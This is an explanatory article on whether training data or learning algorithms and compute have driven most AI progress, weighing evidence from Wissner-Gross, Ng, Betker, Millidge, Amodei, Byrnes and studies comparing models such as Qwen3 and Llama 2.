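# Whether data or the learning algorithm drives AI progress

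## What is being compared

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their abilities through machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of internal numbers, its parameters, until its output matches a body of examples or earns a high score. These systems have improved greatly since the early 2010s, and researchers disagree about what caused most of the improvement. According to the data-centric view, changes in training data explain more of the progress than changes in how systems learn. According to the algorithm-centric view, new architectures, objectives and training methods contributed more. Many researchers add growth in computing power as a third candidate.

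Computation, data and algorithms have all advanced at once, so trends alone cannot settle the argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year. People who agree on the measurements can also disagree about how to label them. Forecasters often split progress into computation and a remainder, which they call "algorithmic progress". Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects that a large part of this remainder is better data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, groups algorithms and data together as "software".

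### Four inputs to a trained system

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 past cases on file and wants a model that diagnoses patients from their symptoms and test results. Four things go into that model.

The data are the case records: which patients they cover, how complete they are, how many there are.

The teaching signal is the information that shows the learner what good output is. Here it could be the treating physician's written diagnosis or a full write-up of the physician's reasoning. A recorded example of someone doing the task, such as the write-up, is called a demonstration. The signal could also be a senior doctor's rating of the model's own answer, or an automatic check of that answer against a later biopsy. A program that checks answers automatically is called a verifier.

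The learning algorithm has three parts. The architecture is the structure of the calculations that turn a record into a diagnosis, the training objective is the quantity to maximise, and the optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which researchers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations).

Data and the teaching signal are easy to confuse because a labelled case contains both. The distinction matters because the same 10,000 patients can be labelled with hurried guesses or with biopsy results. Both inputs fall on the data-centric side of the dispute, since both are part of what a system learns from.

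Real projects rarely change one input at a time. *MamaReason* (2026) trained its clinical model first on 10,122 demonstrations of clinical reasoning and then on scored attempts at 1,000 short case descriptions. The cases, the training signal and the objective all changed between the two stages.

### Copying an expert and scoring an attempt

The simplest way to use the hospital's records is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe its basic form, behavioural cloning, as ordinary prediction: given the situation the expert faced, predict what the expert did. In its most common version the objective is

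maximise Σ log p(action | situation), summed over all the demonstrations,

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the expert's action. In the hospital the situation is the patient's record and the action is the physician's diagnosis. If the model gives the recorded diagnosis a probability of 0.5 in one case and 0.1 in another, the sum of the natural logarithms is about −3.0. Raising the second probability to 0.2 lifts the sum to about −2.3. The logarithm makes it costly to treat the expert's choice as nearly impossible, so training works hardest on the cases where the model is most surprised.

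Language models learn from text in the same way. The situation is the passage so far and the action is the next word (strictly a token, which may be a fragment of a word):

maximise Σ log p(next word | all the words before it), summed over the text.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-word prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning, because a model that learns to predict text is imitating whoever wrote it. This imitation starts in pre-training, the first stage, in which the model predicts huge amounts of text. It often continues at the start of post-training, which covers the later stages. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, point out that general pre-training, a middle stage on curated text and fine-tuning on demonstrations all share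 this objective and differ in their data. This supports the data-centric view, but only modestly, because the architecture and the optimiser can still change when the objective stays the same.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's action with the system's own. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and training aims to

maximise the expected reward, averaged over situations and over the system's own attempts.

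The hospital model would propose a diagnosis and receive a reward of 1 if the biopsy agreed and 0 if it did not. No physician would have to show it the reasoning. This is still similar to imitation. In the basic method, each update is the imitation update for the model's own attempt multiplied by the reward, so with rewards of 0 and 1 the model imitates its own successes. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that training on correct answers therefore cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce one. If the model gives the right diagnosis of a rare disease a probability of one in a thousand, four attempts will include a correct one only about 0.4% of the time. Otherwise there is nothing to reinforce, whereas one demonstration would supply the answer directly.

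Imitation also has a weakness, which Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains with chess. A novice watching a grandmaster sees a strong move every turn, but in positions the novice will rarely reach. Playing without a coach gives the novice practice in relevant positions, but the only feedback is the result of each game, which doesn't show which move lost it.

Medical models show that the choice of training method matters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on examples averaged 30.1 on final-diagnosis accuracy, while a reinforcement-learning model of the same size averaged 38.2. Wei, Lin and colleagues came closer to holding the data constant in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026). They trained three small language models to reproduce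 disease labels for 2,000 chest X-ray reports, then ran reinforcement learning on the same reports, rewarding correct labels and proper format. The second stage improved classification in eight of nine comparisons.

They also tried an alternative second stage, which was further imitation training on 200 reports with the reasoning written out. Reinforcement learning, the algorithm-centric remedy, generally classified better, by a margin that varied between datasets, while the data-centric remedy of written-out reasoning produced better explanations.

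It is less obvious whether data or the algorithm should get the credit for the gain from reinforcement learning. The reports stayed the same, but the labels, which had been answers for the model to copy, became a key for marking its attempts, and the objective changed with them. Millidge counts reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as a true algorithmic advance, but adds that it depends vitally on the datasets and classes the practice environments as data. Song and colleagues go further by rewriting suitable reinforcement-learning objectives as imitation of a changing set of the model's own successful outputs, so that all of training becomes a choice of which data to use, in what proportions and when. On that description, almost any change in training is a change in data, which would make the data-centric view true by definition. It is more useful to count the reward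 or verifier as part of the teaching signal, and the rule that turns rewards into parameter changes as part of the learning algorithm.

### How data can improve

"Better data" covers at least five different things, and they differ in cost and in how far they can go.

The plainest is more of the same: 100,000 cases instead of 10,000.

Filtering keeps the useful part of existing data. The hospital could delete duplicates and records with missing test results. The 2026 study *pretraining progress is mostly data* contrasts two collections of web text. The 2019 collection kept pages with enough upvotes on the forum site Reddit, while the 2025 one used a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model. Filtering here also includes correcting labels. In *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gives the example of transcribers who punctuate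 the same "um, yes please" differently, so the learner gets conflicting labels for identical audio.

Adding data from new sources widens a dataset's coverage. A hospital might add records from a rural clinic whose patients have different diseases. The Pile, a text collection for language models, combined 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions.

AI companies commission some of their training examples. According to Millidge, they pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, answers and reasoning aimed at particular abilities, and two of the firms that organise this work, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion by 2025. AI companies also pay for recordings of people working on a computer and for replicas of popular websites in which a model can practise.

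Finally, synthetic data is training data that comes at least partly from another AI model, a definition that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* calls very broad. It ranges from rewritten web pages to distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If a better architecture produced the stronger model, the improvement from training on its outputs could be credited to either the data or the algorithm.

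### A common unit

Researchers compare a cleaner dataset with a better optimiser by converting the improvement from each into compute. The compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old training recipe needs 100 units of compute to reach a given score and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4. A developer who uses 100 units with the new recipe gets the performance the old one would have reached with 400, and Epoch AI calls those 400 units "effective compute".

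The gain from a new method can vary with the amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Suppose the new method needs 25 units of compute where the old one needs 100, but only 400 where the old one needs 10,000. The gain rises from 4 to 25, so the new method is a scale-dependent improvement. If a laboratory bought more chips every year, its methods would seem to keep getting better even if nobody had invented anything new.

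A researcher can compare two learning algorithms on one dataset using validation loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text. Comparing two datasets requires an outside test, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data, and the result then depends on which test the researcher chooses.

Distillation can also inflate the figure. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute, an apparent gain of about 33-fold. But training both models takes about 103% of the teacher's compute, so distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists for other reasons.

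Sometimes the old recipe does not reach the new score with any amount of compute that anyone has tried. For these cases, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, look for a smaller improved model that beats a larger unimproved one. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

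### Three meanings of "matters more"

In the hospital example, with invented numbers, the hospital can use at most 100 units of compute. A model accurate enough for the regulator would take 1,600 units with the original records and architecture. In 2018 the staff finish cleaning the records, which cuts the requirement by a factor of 8, to 200 units, still more than the hospital can use. In 2024 a new architecture halves the requirement to 100 units, so the hospital gets its model.

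One way to compare data and the learning algorithm is by the share of past gains each supplied. The total gain is 16-fold, or four doublings. Three doublings came from the records and one from the architecture, so data accounts for three quarters of the gain, counted in doublings.

Another way to compare data and algorithms is to ask which one was missing and so delayed the breakthrough. The clean records were available from 2018, but the architecture was not available until 2024, so on this reading the algorithm was what mattered.

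One can also ask what limits the system in the end. Suppose the physicians who wrote the diagnoses all mistake one rare disease for a common one, and that this affects 5% of patients. The limit is then the teaching signal, because a model that imitates the physicians perfectly will be wrong about the same 5%. More records from the same physicians or a third architecture will not help, but biopsy results would. Random mistakes are less serious, because a model that learns from many physicians can average them out.

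The same short history therefore supports three answers that do not contradict each other. Much of the disagreement between the two views comes from using evidence for one reading of the question to support another. For example, showing that data accounts for a large share of past gains does not prove that data was the bottleneck, and an algorithm that removed a bottleneck in 2024 may do nothing to reduce the errors that remain.

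### When shares stop making sense

The three-quarters figure depended on a convenient assumption, that each improvement was worth the same with or without the other. Change the story so that the old records are one-line notes, the new ones are full patient histories, and the new architecture's only advantage is that it can make use of long documents. The compute-efficiency gains might then look like this:

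| | One-line notes | Full histories |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 1 | 1 |
| New architecture | 1 | 16 |

If the histories are added first, they have no effect, and the architecture appears to produce the whole factor of 16. If the architecture is changed first, the histories appear to produce all of it. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted as Lewontin 2006). In his example, two men build a wall. If both are bricklayers, counting each man's bricks shows who built more of it. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, measuring the mortar against the bricks is no sensible way to divide the credit.

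One convention for still splitting the credit is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could have been added. In the table, this gives each side two doublings. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applies the method to algorithms, compute and data in image recognition. The split is fair in a defined sense, but the hospital can't use it to predict what would happen if it bought only the histories.

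How much this matters in practice has to be measured. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that data and model improvements acted mostly independently in small language models. In contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of algorithmic changes gave a 7.9-fold gain when combined, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

Lewontin also warned that any such division holds only for the population in which it was measured. If every laboratory used the same architecture, differences between their models could come only from data and compute. Architecture would explain none of those differences, even though no model would run without one. Research benchmarks have the opposite bias. As Ng observes, machine-learning researchers spent decades holding the dataset fixed while they improved the code. The resulting record can show only what better code achieved.

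## The case that data drives progress

Supporters of the data-centric view have mostly argued for it in short essays and talks, and they do not all make the same claim. Some explain what held back past breakthroughs, while others advise engineers on what to work on over the next month. These claims are separate because data could be the best thing to work on today even if algorithms produced most of the progress so far.

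### Old algorithms and new datasets

The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross used figures to support this view in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), an essay for the online magazine Edge. He listed six well-publicised advances and gave the age of the main algorithm and main dataset behind each.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age (years) | Dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
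| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sources | 1 |
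| Google's GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet's labelled photographs | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |
| **Average** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

Wissner-Gross infers from the gap that datasets may have been the limiting factor. He says the algorithms behind breakthroughs are often "latent", meaning that they are already published and become useful once someone has a large, high-quality dataset and tunes them for current hardware. He suggests that deliberately building datasets could bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

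Two of his six cases are odd choices. Deep Blue won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and the grandmaster games only helped it choose its openings. The Atari player learned from its own attempts, and its "dataset" was a set of games to practise on, not recordings of play. Dropping both cases barely changes the result, as the other four average 18.0 years for the algorithms and 2.0 for the datasets.

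A bigger problem is that Wissner-Gross usually dates an algorithm from the first publication of the general method, but a dataset from when the particular collection was gathered, released or last updated. He traces GoogLeNet back to the convolutional networks of 1989, which scan an image for small patterns. But GoogLeNet was a far deeper network, of a kind that first won a major image-recognition competition in 2012, with AlexNet. He counts Q-learning, a method for estimating the future reward of each possible action, as 23 years old, but DeepMind's Atari player used the deep Q-network, which the company introduced in 2013 to learn directly from the screen. Using the 2012 and 2013 dates for just these two cases lowers the average age of the algorithms from 18.2 years to 10.8. Neither algorithm is then older than its dataset, since GoogLeNet's algorithm is two years old and its dataset four,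 and the Atari algorithm is the same age as its collection of games.

One could instead date the datasets as generously as he dates the algorithms. Some of Watson's documents came from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books that began in 1971. Counting from then makes the collection 40 years old instead of one, and raises the average for datasets from 2.7 years to 9.2. Either correction cuts the gap roughly in half, from over 15 years to eight or nine.

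Even the smaller gap is weak evidence about causes. Any ambitious project will use the newest data it can get, so its data will be recent whether or not data was scarce. The table would also look the same if old algorithms had needed faster chips rather than new data.

Wissner-Gross also made a forecast, which is a better test. In 2016 he thought that, given the right training text, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works and pass standardised human exams within a few years. Language models trained on huge text collections later did both, which supports the data-centric view. But they used the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers did not publish until 2017.

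### Models as commodities

From about 2016, members of Hazy Research, Christopher Ré's lab at Stanford, toured universities and companies arguing that machine-learning models were becoming commodities and that training data would drive progress instead. Their informal account, *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data‑Centric AI*, uses the term "new-model-itis" for teams writing another model to avoid the messier work of understanding their problem.

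Hazy Research also roughly estimates that, in benchmark results after 2017, better ways of feeding data to models added about ten points of accuracy, while the models themselves added only a few tenths of a point. The data methods include augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, such as flipped or cropped photographs, and weak supervision, which replaces hand labelling with labels from many cheap, unreliable sources. The figures come from a self-described "biased retrospective" and are not based on a controlled experiment.

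The ten points may also not all count against algorithms. Snorkel, the laboratory's own system for weak supervision, estimates how reliable each source of labels is and which sources tend to make the same mistakes, without any correct labels for comparison. The gain counts as a data improvement because Snorkel produces better training labels, but Snorkel is itself a statistical method that somebody had to invent. The ten-point estimate is therefore better evidence that training data matters than that inventing new methods doesn't.

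Andrew Ng brought the idea to a much wider audience in 2021. In his talk *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021), he argues that for many practical applications the code is "basically a solved problem", because anyone can download a good neural network. He says engineers should therefore hold the code fixed and work on the data.

Ng's main example is a steel plant that used a system to detect 39 types of defect in photographs of steel sheets. The system was 76% accurate, and the plant wanted 90%. Several teams spent months adjusting the model and trying other architectures without improving its accuracy. An engineer from Ng's company, Landing AI, then worked on the data and passed 90% in about two weeks. One problem was that two people had drawn boxes around specks of lubricant in different ways, so the system learned from conflicting labels. Only about 30 of roughly 10,000 images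 contained that defect, so presumably the engineer fixed other labels too. The account comes from Landing AI, which builds tools for this kind of work.

Ng also gives a theoretical reason why consistent labels matter more when data is scarce. If a clear rule connects images to labels, a trained system's error can shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. If the labels are noisy, the avoidable part of the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 then cuts the avoidable error a hundredfold with clean labels but only tenfold with noisy ones. The slower rate is acceptable for a consumer internet company with 100 million images but not for a factory with 50 pictures of a defect.

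Ng has such small-data organisations in mind. In MIT Sloan's *Why it’s time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*, he says that every hospital may need a system trained on its own records, because each hospital codes them differently. He also says it is time to work on data because algorithms have improved so much. His advice therefore rests on earlier algorithmic progress, and the steel plant example does not show that data produced most of the earlier advances.

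*What Data‑Centric AI is Not*, from Stanford's Hazy Research group, also rejects an either-or choice and describes an emphasis that shifts back and forth between data and models. The group favours data for practical reasons, because statisticians have spent decades working out how to reason about data, while nobody has a comparable theory of neural network architectures.

### The same data, the same model

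James Betker makes a much stronger claim in a short blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), where he writes that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else." After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he had noticed that models trained on the same dataset for long enough end up behaving the same way, provided they are large enough. Image generators with quite different architectures produced the same pictures, and so did two different methods of generating them, one that builds a picture piece by piece and one, called diffusion, that starts from random noise and gradually removes it.

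There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this from models that learn by prediction. Their average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(data) + KL(data ‖ model).

H(data), the entropy, is how unpredictable the data is, and no model can reduce it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and it is zero only when the two match. If "fever" follows "the patient has a" 60% of the time in some collection of text, and nothing else in the context helps predict the next word, the best prediction any architecture can make is a 60% probability of "fever". Training therefore moves every sufficiently flexible model toward the same probabilities.

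But the formula describes the result of training with unlimited data and computation, and real projects stop long before that. Betker allows for this when he describes everything other than the dataset as a means of efficiently turning compute into an approximation of that dataset. This efficiency matters a great deal to a developer with a fixed budget. The formula also doesn't specify how a model handles inputs unlike anything in its training data. Two architectures could match the data equally well and still behave differently on such inputs.

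Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested a version of Betker's claim on language models. Using more than 6,000 saved checkpoints (snapshots of models taken during training), they compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on test questions. The relation followed a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach and K and κ are constants fitted to the results. They then changed one thing at a time. Switching the training data moved the curve substantially. Switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which has a very different design called a state-space model, hardly moved it, and neither did changes in model size or optimiser settings.

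So two models with the same training data and a similar training loss should do about equally well on the tests, whatever their architecture. This is the best measured support for Betker, and it goes beyond the formula because the test questions were different from the training text. It does not address how much compute each architecture needs. If a Mamba model needed ten times the compute of a Llama model to reach the same loss, both would still sit on the same curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to curate data for performance and to choose architectures for training efficiency. On that view, algorithms still determine how far along the curve a given amount of compute can take a model.

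### Four breakthroughs and four data sources

In *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), the researcher Jack Morris supports this argument with four breakthroughs that led to current language models, pairing each with a source of data that nobody had used at scale before. Deep neural networks became prominent in 2012, when AlexNet learned from ImageNet. Transformers, introduced in 2017, learned from web text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trained models on people's ratings of their answers. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learned from verifiers.

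Morris argues that the underlying methods were mostly available by the 1990s. The standard training objective for predicting text goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning used on language models goes back to 1992. He also suggests that another architecture might have coped with ImageNet if nobody had built AlexNet, and that without transformers the field might have settled for an older design or a state-space model. As evidence, he describes researchers who matched the performance of BERT, an early transformer, by training a state-space model on the same data. He takes this as a hint that each dataset limits performance no matter how much the model improves. The next breakthrough should then come from a new source of data, and he suggests video or robots.

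Morris dates training on human feedback to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method in 2017. The earlier date supports his case, because the method existed for years before anyone used it with large-scale ratings to train a chatbot.

The other cases support the argument less well. Morris writes that transformers "unlocked" the web, which implies that the text was already there. It was, long before 2017, and ImageNet was available for about two years before AlexNet. If the data already existed, something else was missing, either the architecture or enough computing power. His history shows that each breakthrough involved a new source of data, but not that a lack of data had been holding the field back.

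His state-space example is also evidence that architecture matters. The researchers needed about a year and hundreds of adjustments to match the transformer, so an arbitrary architecture evidently would not have matched it. They also had the transformer's score as a target. When two well-designed models tie on one dataset, the data may well be limiting both, but the tie provides little evidence about how a worse design would have performed.

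### Qwen3 and Llama 2

Beren Millidge, whose objection to the term "algorithmic progress" opened this dispute, makes the most specific comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, perform vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although he considers their architecture and training setup practically the same. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people want models to do.

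The developers' papers largely support his claim about the architecture. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a transformer with four refinements: RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary position embeddings and, in the larger models, grouped-query attention. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the same four for its standard models, plus QK-Norm, a step that keeps training stable.

The performance gap is easiest to judge between two models that differ greatly in size but used about the same training compute, which is commonly approximated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

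| | Llama 2 70B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 4 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Approximate compute (FLOPs) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 87.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 51.2 | 72.6 |

Qwen3-4B scores higher than Llama 2 70B on all three tests, by 31 points in mathematics, even though its training used compute inefficiently. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Llama 2 70B had about 29 and Qwen3-4B had 9,000. A small model trained on that much data takes little compute to run, but training it this way isn't the most efficient use of training compute. The developers tested their models with slightly different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

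This is good evidence for Millidge's view, though slightly less clear-cut than he suggests. Qwen's developers used earlier models to extract text from PDFs and to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code, and the table leaves out the compute that went into those models. They also changed the training schedule, using three stages with different data.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also shows a clear architectural gain. Some Qwen3 models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into many parts and activates only a few for each token. These models matched the standard ones on the same pre-training data with a fifth of the active parameters. Since the compute for each token depends mainly on the active parameters, that is roughly a fivefold reduction in compute per token. Millidge lists finer-grained experts among recent algorithmic improvements, but as a minor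 one.

He admits that he has measured little, saying he is fairly sure "from experience" and calling his evidence "theoretically just vibes". Some of his argument concerns models that probably don't exist, such as one the size of GPT-4 trained on GPT-3's data, which he expects would be much worse than GPT-4. He also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including a new optimiser and bigger changes to architectures. He proposed testing the question by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* has since run this experiment on small models and found that data produced the larger gain.

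Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls Millidge's argument the best case for the data-centric view and finds his point about synthetic data and distillation the strongest part. But it argues that something else must also be contributing, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found extremely fast progress.

### Training for the test

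Average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century. Researchers usually attribute this trend, known as the Flynn effect, to schooling and other changes in people's surroundings. Millidge thinks language models' scores have risen for a similar reason, because their training data has changed. He compares two children of equal aptitude who sit the same exam, one who grew up in the jungle and one whose parents have drilled them for it since birth. Llama 2 is like the first child, having learned mostly from web pages that happened to include some mathematics and code. Qwen3 is like the second, having practised on huge quantities of synthetic exercises resembling the exam.

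One objection is that if developers choose training data to suit the benchmarks, scores will rise more than ability does, and researchers who use those benchmarks to measure progress will overestimate how much the data contributes. Epoch AI raises the same worry about models that developers have "bench maxxed", but guesses that the distortion is modest because the models do generalise to some extent.

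Qwen's results look a little like the effect of drilling on particular subjects. Qwen3-4B used about as much compute as the previous generation's 7-billion-parameter model, which was larger but was trained on half as many tokens. Qwen3-4B scores about a point lower on MMLU (73.0 against 74.2) but about four points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (54.1 against 49.8). The improvement came roughly where Qwen's developers had aimed it, since they had increased the share of science, coding, reasoning and synthetic data in the second stage of training.

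Millidge accepts that a drilled model loses some knowledge. Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. He replies that nobody needs this knowledge and that the benchmarks cover abilities people want. That is fair for a benchmark made of real work, such as fixing software bugs, but less convincing for multiple-choice questions, which test those abilities only indirectly.

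In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers scored web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, then trained models on the best-matching tenth of the text. They removed text that overlapped with the test questions. Across more than 500 models, this method was 2.1 times as compute-efficient as a strong existing filter and 4.7 times as compute-efficient as using unfiltered text. The models did best on the ten targeted benchmarks, but their broader abilities suffered somewhat.

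The researchers then selected documents using 39 other benchmarks and tested the models on the original ten. These models matched or beat those trained with the existing filter. This suggests that data chosen for a wide range of tasks produces abilities that carry over, so Millidge's answer holds up reasonably well for such data, though less well for data aimed at a short list of popular tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also found that larger models do better with looser filtering. The best choice was to keep the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOPs and the top 30% at 10²³, so a filter tuned on small models can discard text that a large one could use.

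The objection weakens the data-centric view less than it might seem to. If data accounts for three of four doublings in measured progress, and one of those three is only drilling for the benchmarks, then real progress is three doublings, two of them from data. Data's share falls from three quarters to two thirds. Removing the inflated gains leaves less progress to explain, but it doesn't show that the remaining progress came from algorithms.

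### Experts on the payroll again

In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules. Millidge thinks AI companies are doing the same thing on a much larger scale when they pay experts to write examples instead of rules. He reasons that if models need experts to cover every skill so thoroughly, they must still lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence would have. The importance of data therefore made him slightly less optimistic about how soon such a system will arrive.

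One commenter in *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, offers the opposite reading, in which companies find a valuable skill that their models lack, build training material for it, add it to the next training run and repeat. That process might automate most jobs within a decade or so even if the models never learn as efficiently as people do. Models also pick up some skills without being trained on them, and the commenter gives the example of Anthropic's Claude getting better at the video game Pokémon. The commenter does not claim to know which reading is right. The answer depends largely on how far a model's abilities extend beyond its training examples, which outsiders find hard to measure because the companies disclose little about their training data.

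## The case that algorithms and computation drive progress

Some researchers who doubt the data-centric view credit better algorithms for AI progress. Others credit growing computing power, and they partly disagree with the first group because they expect most clever algorithms to be short-lived.

### Compute multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guesses that new ideas improve compute efficiency by a total of "maybe ~4x/year". He calls these ideas "compute multipliers". A 2x multiplier halves the cost of training a model of a given ability. He says that every leading AI company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and occasionally finds one of about 10x.

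Two 2x improvements in a year would produce a 4x gain, and eight 1.2x improvements would produce slightly more, since 1.2⁸ is about 4.3. At a rate of 4x a year, a single 10x improvement would equal about 20 months of progress. This arithmetic assumes that the gains multiply when improvements are combined, and the tests by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they often don't.

Amodei adds that when training gets cheaper, companies still spend as much as before, or more, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. His example of technical invention is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It came close to the best American models on some tasks and cost much less to train. He credits this mostly to engineering, in particular a new way of handling the model's working memory and a more extreme mixture-of-experts design. He takes no position on reports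 that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models, which would mean that part of the saving came from data.

### Sixteen thousand times cheaper

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, does not believe the 4x-a-year figure. Amodei has worked on transformer language models for at least seven years, and at that rate algorithms alone would have cut the cost of training about 16,000-fold (4⁷) in seven years. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, thinks that is "nuts".

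His own estimate is far lower. The transformer was a large gain, but he thinks all the improvements since 2018 in architectures, optimisers and similar areas add up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5x for five smaller refinements together, and another 2x for tricks that his main source did not test.

Byrnes suspects that much of the rest is double-counting. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys twice as many, and the extra traffic between them lowers the figure to 40% until its engineers restore it to 60%. The company now has twice as much useful computation. But if the engineers record their fix as a 1.5x multiplier, and an outside analyst records the new chips as a doubling of compute, the two figures multiply to 3x. The same can happen when engineers adapt a training run to a new chip that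 is fast at low-precision arithmetic, because figures for hardware progress already include the chip's higher speed. Such tuning is also limited, since no chip can exceed 100% of its theoretical speed.

One commenter replied that Amodei was guessing the current rate, not the average over seven years. Byrnes reworded the passage but still reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000x, because three 10x finds would make 1,000x before counting the smaller ones. That minimum looks too high. Amodei mentions that his team's 2020 estimate was 1.68x a year and says that progress has probably sped up since. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68x to 4x over seven years, the total would be about 800x, which is a twentieth of 16,000x but still far more than Byrnes's tenfold figure. This is only a rough check, because the 2020 estimate leaves out hardware and efficiency work.

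The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* offers some support for a faster rate today. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability has recently fallen by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is the rate at which developers match a capability that someone has already reached, which is presumably easier than reaching it first.

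A different reply weakens the algorithm-centric view more. Some readers had always assumed that the multipliers included better data. One of them, commenting on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who lists better training datasets among the sources of the gains in his summary of Amodei's idea. Byrnes doubts this because Amodei's own examples are architecture and hardware. But if Ball is right, the 4x figure combines data with algorithms and can't be used to argue for either. Epoch AI cites Amodei in support of its own estimates of software progress, which have the same problem because they also combine the two.

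Byrnes's tally may also be too low. One commenter noted that it relies on the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which tested only a handful of refinements, while the field has produced more than 40. The commenter credits one that the study didn't test, an optimiser called Muon, with a gain of about 2x by itself. A co-author replied that the study's mid-2023 cutoff was deliberate and that the later inventions are important.

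The same commenter gave an apparent example of a large algorithmic gain. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, reach a given score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, with about a tenth of the compute that two families of models from 2023 need. Neither distillation nor synthetic data was involved. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as many books. Neither of them could rule out the other's explanation, and nobody else can either, because the models' developers changed too many things at once.

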